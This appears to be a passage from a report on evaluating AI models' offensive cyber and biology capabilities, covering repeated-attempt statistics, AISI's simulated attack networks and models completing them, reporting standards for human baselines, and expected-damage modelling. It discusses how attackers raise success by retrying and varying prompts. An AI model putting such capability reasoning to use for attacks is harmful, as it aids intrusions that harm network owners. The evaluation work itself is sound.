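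It can be hard to tell why a model stalls. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open model GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 of the 32 steps on another network. AISI couldn't tell from this progress alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long plan going. Extra tries probably help more when a model sometimes fails to follow its plan than when it lacks a skill. They do help in some cases, since *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which tested models on several realistic networks, found that results varied a lot from run to run.

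An average success rate of 8% over many tasks can therefore mean very different things for an attacker who tries one of them 20 times:

| How the 8% average arises | Average chance of success in 20 tries |
|---|---|
| The model has an 8% chance on every task | 81% |
| It has a 32% chance on a quarter of the tasks and none on the rest | 25% |
| It always solves 8% of the tasks and never solves the rest | 8% |

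To find out which applies, the evaluator has to run the model many times on the task that matters. Even 20 failures in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. A model with a 1% chance of success per try would fail all 20 about 82% of the time, but an attacker who could make 100 independent tries would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Attackers can also vary their tries by rewording the instructions, switching to another model, or giving each run notes on the previous one. Each try is then more likely to succeed than the one before, so an attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than the formula for independent tries predicts.

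Repeated attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked. In hacking, an agent can usually check whether it got in, even if its user knows nothing about security.

In biology, recognising a success may take an expert or an experiment. Suppose a model writes 20 protocols, each with an 8% chance of working, and a novice can't tell the good ones from the bad. A novice who tries one still has only an 8% chance of success. With enough materials to try three, the chance that at least one works rises to 22%. A specialist who could discard the obviously bad protocols would have a much better chance with the same 20. When a test is meant to represent a novice, the number of attempts should depend on how many experiments the novice could run, not on how many answers the model could write.

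### How long a verdict lasts

A sound conclusion about today's models can be wrong for models released two months later. AISI's simulated networks are an example. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, and Cooling Tower is an attack on an industrial control system. AISI planted weaknesses in both for models to find. Zero Energy, the hardest, has stronger security and no planted weaknesses.

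| Published | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | The Last Ones | Best run completed 22 of 32 steps |
| Early 2026 | Cooling Tower | Best run completed 3 of 7 steps |
| April 2026 | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| April 2026 | Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview failed to finish |
| May 2026 | The Last Ones | A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
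| May 2026 | Cooling Tower | The newer Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in none |

The early study covered models released up to February 2026. AISI found that, with 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6. A developer's claim in February that no model could finish the attack would have been true for about two months. In April, according to AISI, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps with up to 100 million tokens, matching the best single run in the early study.

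The human times for The Last Ones are estimated rather than measured, and AISI doesn't explain in its announcements why it raised the total from 14 hours to 20. The best run in the early study covered about 6 of the original 14 hours. That is between 30% and 60% of the new total, depending on which steps the extra six hours belong to. The estimate matters less once a model finishes the whole attack.

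A verdict can also become outdated when a developer updates an existing model. AISI explains that the May results for Mythos Preview came from a newer version of the same model. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. That rise could be luck with so few attempts, but the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the previous one never did. A developer therefore has to say exactly which version it tested, and test again if it changes the model before release.

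AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy network with the security firm SpecterOps and expected it to last longer, but models solved it the first time AISI used it (Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Some coverage compared GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, just over five hours, with the five months of building. Thesis9 points out that this compares making a test with passing it, so it is not a human baseline. AISI says Zero Energy is significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely by how much. Timing the same experts on both tests would give at least a rough answer.

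Earlier findings were more reassuring. In June, *AgentCyberRange* concluded that AI systems were still far from reliably carrying out attacks from start to finish. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. AISI then saw the same model break into a hardened network in every run it completed. The targets were different, and AISI's models had started with more access than intended, so Irregular's observation may have been correct. But it would have been a poor basis for claiming that the model couldn't break into hardened targets.

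The network in the Zero Energy test was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search through (Thesis9). Nobody was monitoring it, so the test doesn't show whether the models could avoid detection. In the next version, AISI plans separate tests for starting outside the network and starting with access already gained. Where GPT-5.6 Sol failed, AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

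No human baseline was needed to conclude that the Astra models are dangerous. OpenAI defines its "Critical" threshold for hacking by the target and the model's independence, not by a level of human skill. A model can meet it, for example, by devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a high-level goal, however long a person would take to do the same. Human baselines are more useful for interpreting a model's failure.

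A developer can make a finding that a model is below the limit stay valid for longer by requiring a margin between the model's result and the limit, but the margin may not last long. If a model's time horizon is a quarter of the limit, later models reach the limit after two doublings. That would take a little over nine months at AISI's 4.7-month doubling time for hacking, and recent progress has been faster. A developer that tests once a year would therefore learn that its models had reached the limit only after it had happened.

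### Questions for a reader of a model report

A reader can judge a developer's verdict only if the developer describes the baseline. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lists what the description should include. Its developers consulted 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. They wrote it for benchmarks, but say that many of its criteria also apply to hacking. Its items on human baselines and on interpreting results translate into these questions:

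- Who took the test, and how did the developer recruit them?
- How did people score, and how did their test differ from the model's?
- What did the developer do to get people's best work?
- If nobody took the test, why not, and what is the model's score compared with instead?
- What does the developer conclude about the model, and which results support that?
- What result would have changed the conclusion, and did the developer write this down before testing?
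- What does the developer expect of models in the near future?
- How much time was there to interpret the results before release, and did anyone disagree about them?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra gives the number of experts behind several of its biology baselines, which helps readers see how uncertain those baselines are. On TroubleshootingBench, for example, OpenAI uses the 80th-percentile score of only 12 scientists, which depends on the best two or three scores. There is a 7% chance that 12 randomly chosen scientists would all score below the true 80th percentile of their profession. The true 80th percentile could therefore be well above the 36% that OpenAI uses, or below it.

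The card also accounts for refusals, which are one difference between testing the model and testing people, by giving Astra's scores both with refusals counted as wrong and with refusals counted as correct. If OpenAI had reported only the lower score on the tacit knowledge test, the model would have looked clearly weaker than the experts.

Readers need to know the experts' time limits, pay and permitted tools to judge whether the experts did their best. Under the conditions Zhang and colleagues report for the virology test, OpenAI's mark is what a good virologist scores working alone and fairly quickly. Readers would need the same details for the other tests before treating the marks on those tests as the limit of what scientists can do.

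Astra beat the mark on two tests and missed it on the other two, with refusals counted as wrong. OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as able to help novices, which is the cautious choice. But a developer with the same scores could have pointed to the two failures and concluded the opposite. A rule written in advance, for example that beating any one mark is enough, would prevent a developer from choosing whichever tests suit it.

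Claims outside the safety tests can leave even the simplest of these questions unanswered. OpenAI wrote on its release page for Astra that the model beat a human baseline for efficient use of actions on 96% of levels in ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, "effectively reaching human parity". The statement doesn't identify the people in the baseline, so readers can't tell from it whether the model matched a typical person or the best of several hundred, which would be a very different achievement.

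*STREAM (ChemBio)* assesses how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could satisfy every item on human baselines with a weak baseline, such as three of its own employees tested for ten minutes, if it reported this clearly. Readers could then at least see that the baseline was weak. When details are too dangerous to publish, such as which laboratory steps most experts fail, the standard recommends giving them to an independent body like AISI and including that body's statement in the report.

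### From task difficulty to expected damage

Even a well-supported verdict, such as "below practitioner level", doesn't say how much harm a model might cause. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, argue that without an estimate of the harm, nobody can tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. They therefore try to convert benchmark results into expected damage. For each of nine types of cyberattack, they estimate

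expected damage per year = N × F × P × D

where N is the number of attackers, F is how many attacks each makes per year, P is the chance that an attack succeeds, and D is the damage a successful attack causes.

They first estimated these factors for a world with little or no use of AI, using threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. They then asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty from Cybench and BountyBench, two sets of security exercises. Nine security experts answered for one type of attack in a Delphi study. Language models simulating experts answered for that type and the others, and one human expert checked their answers for implausible values. Finally, a computer simulation drew values for all the factors many times to produce a range of possible damage.

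In an invented example, 100 groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% of attacks succeed, and each success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year. Experts think that a model able to solve the harder tasks would raise the number of groups to 120, the attacks per group to 15 and the success rate to 8%. Together, these moderate increases raise the expected damage to $28.8 million a year.

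The uncertainties multiply too. If experts know each of the four factors only to within a factor of two, and their errors are independent, the total is uncertain by a factor of four. The damage with AI could then be anywhere from about $7 million, which is less than the estimate without AI, to $115 million. If the experts overestimate all four factors, or underestimate all four, the total could be wrong by a factor of 16.

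Murray and colleagues found this kind of uncertainty among their experts. Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than estimates of probabilities. The experts also disagreed more about the effect of AI as the benchmark tasks became harder, so their estimates are least certain for the most capable models. The simulated experts were more confident than the human ones and often predicted less uplift, so an evaluator who relied on them would often get lower estimates of risk with misleadingly narrow ranges.

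For seven of the nine types of attack, the estimates implied that the AI of the time had increased the total risk. Neither low-skilled nor high-skilled attackers consistently gained more, and all four factors contributed. The researchers advise against using their exact figures to make decisions, but argue that publishing numbers is still worthwhile because experts who disagree about the risk can see which factor they disagree about. This is a good reason to make such estimates, but they are still too imprecise to serve as a pass mark.

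Better human baselines would improve only part of the calculation. Measuring practitioners' success rates with and without a model can help estimate P, but not the number of attackers or the damage they do. In the invented example, even a perfect measurement of P would reduce the uncertainty in the total only from a factor of 4 to about 3.3.
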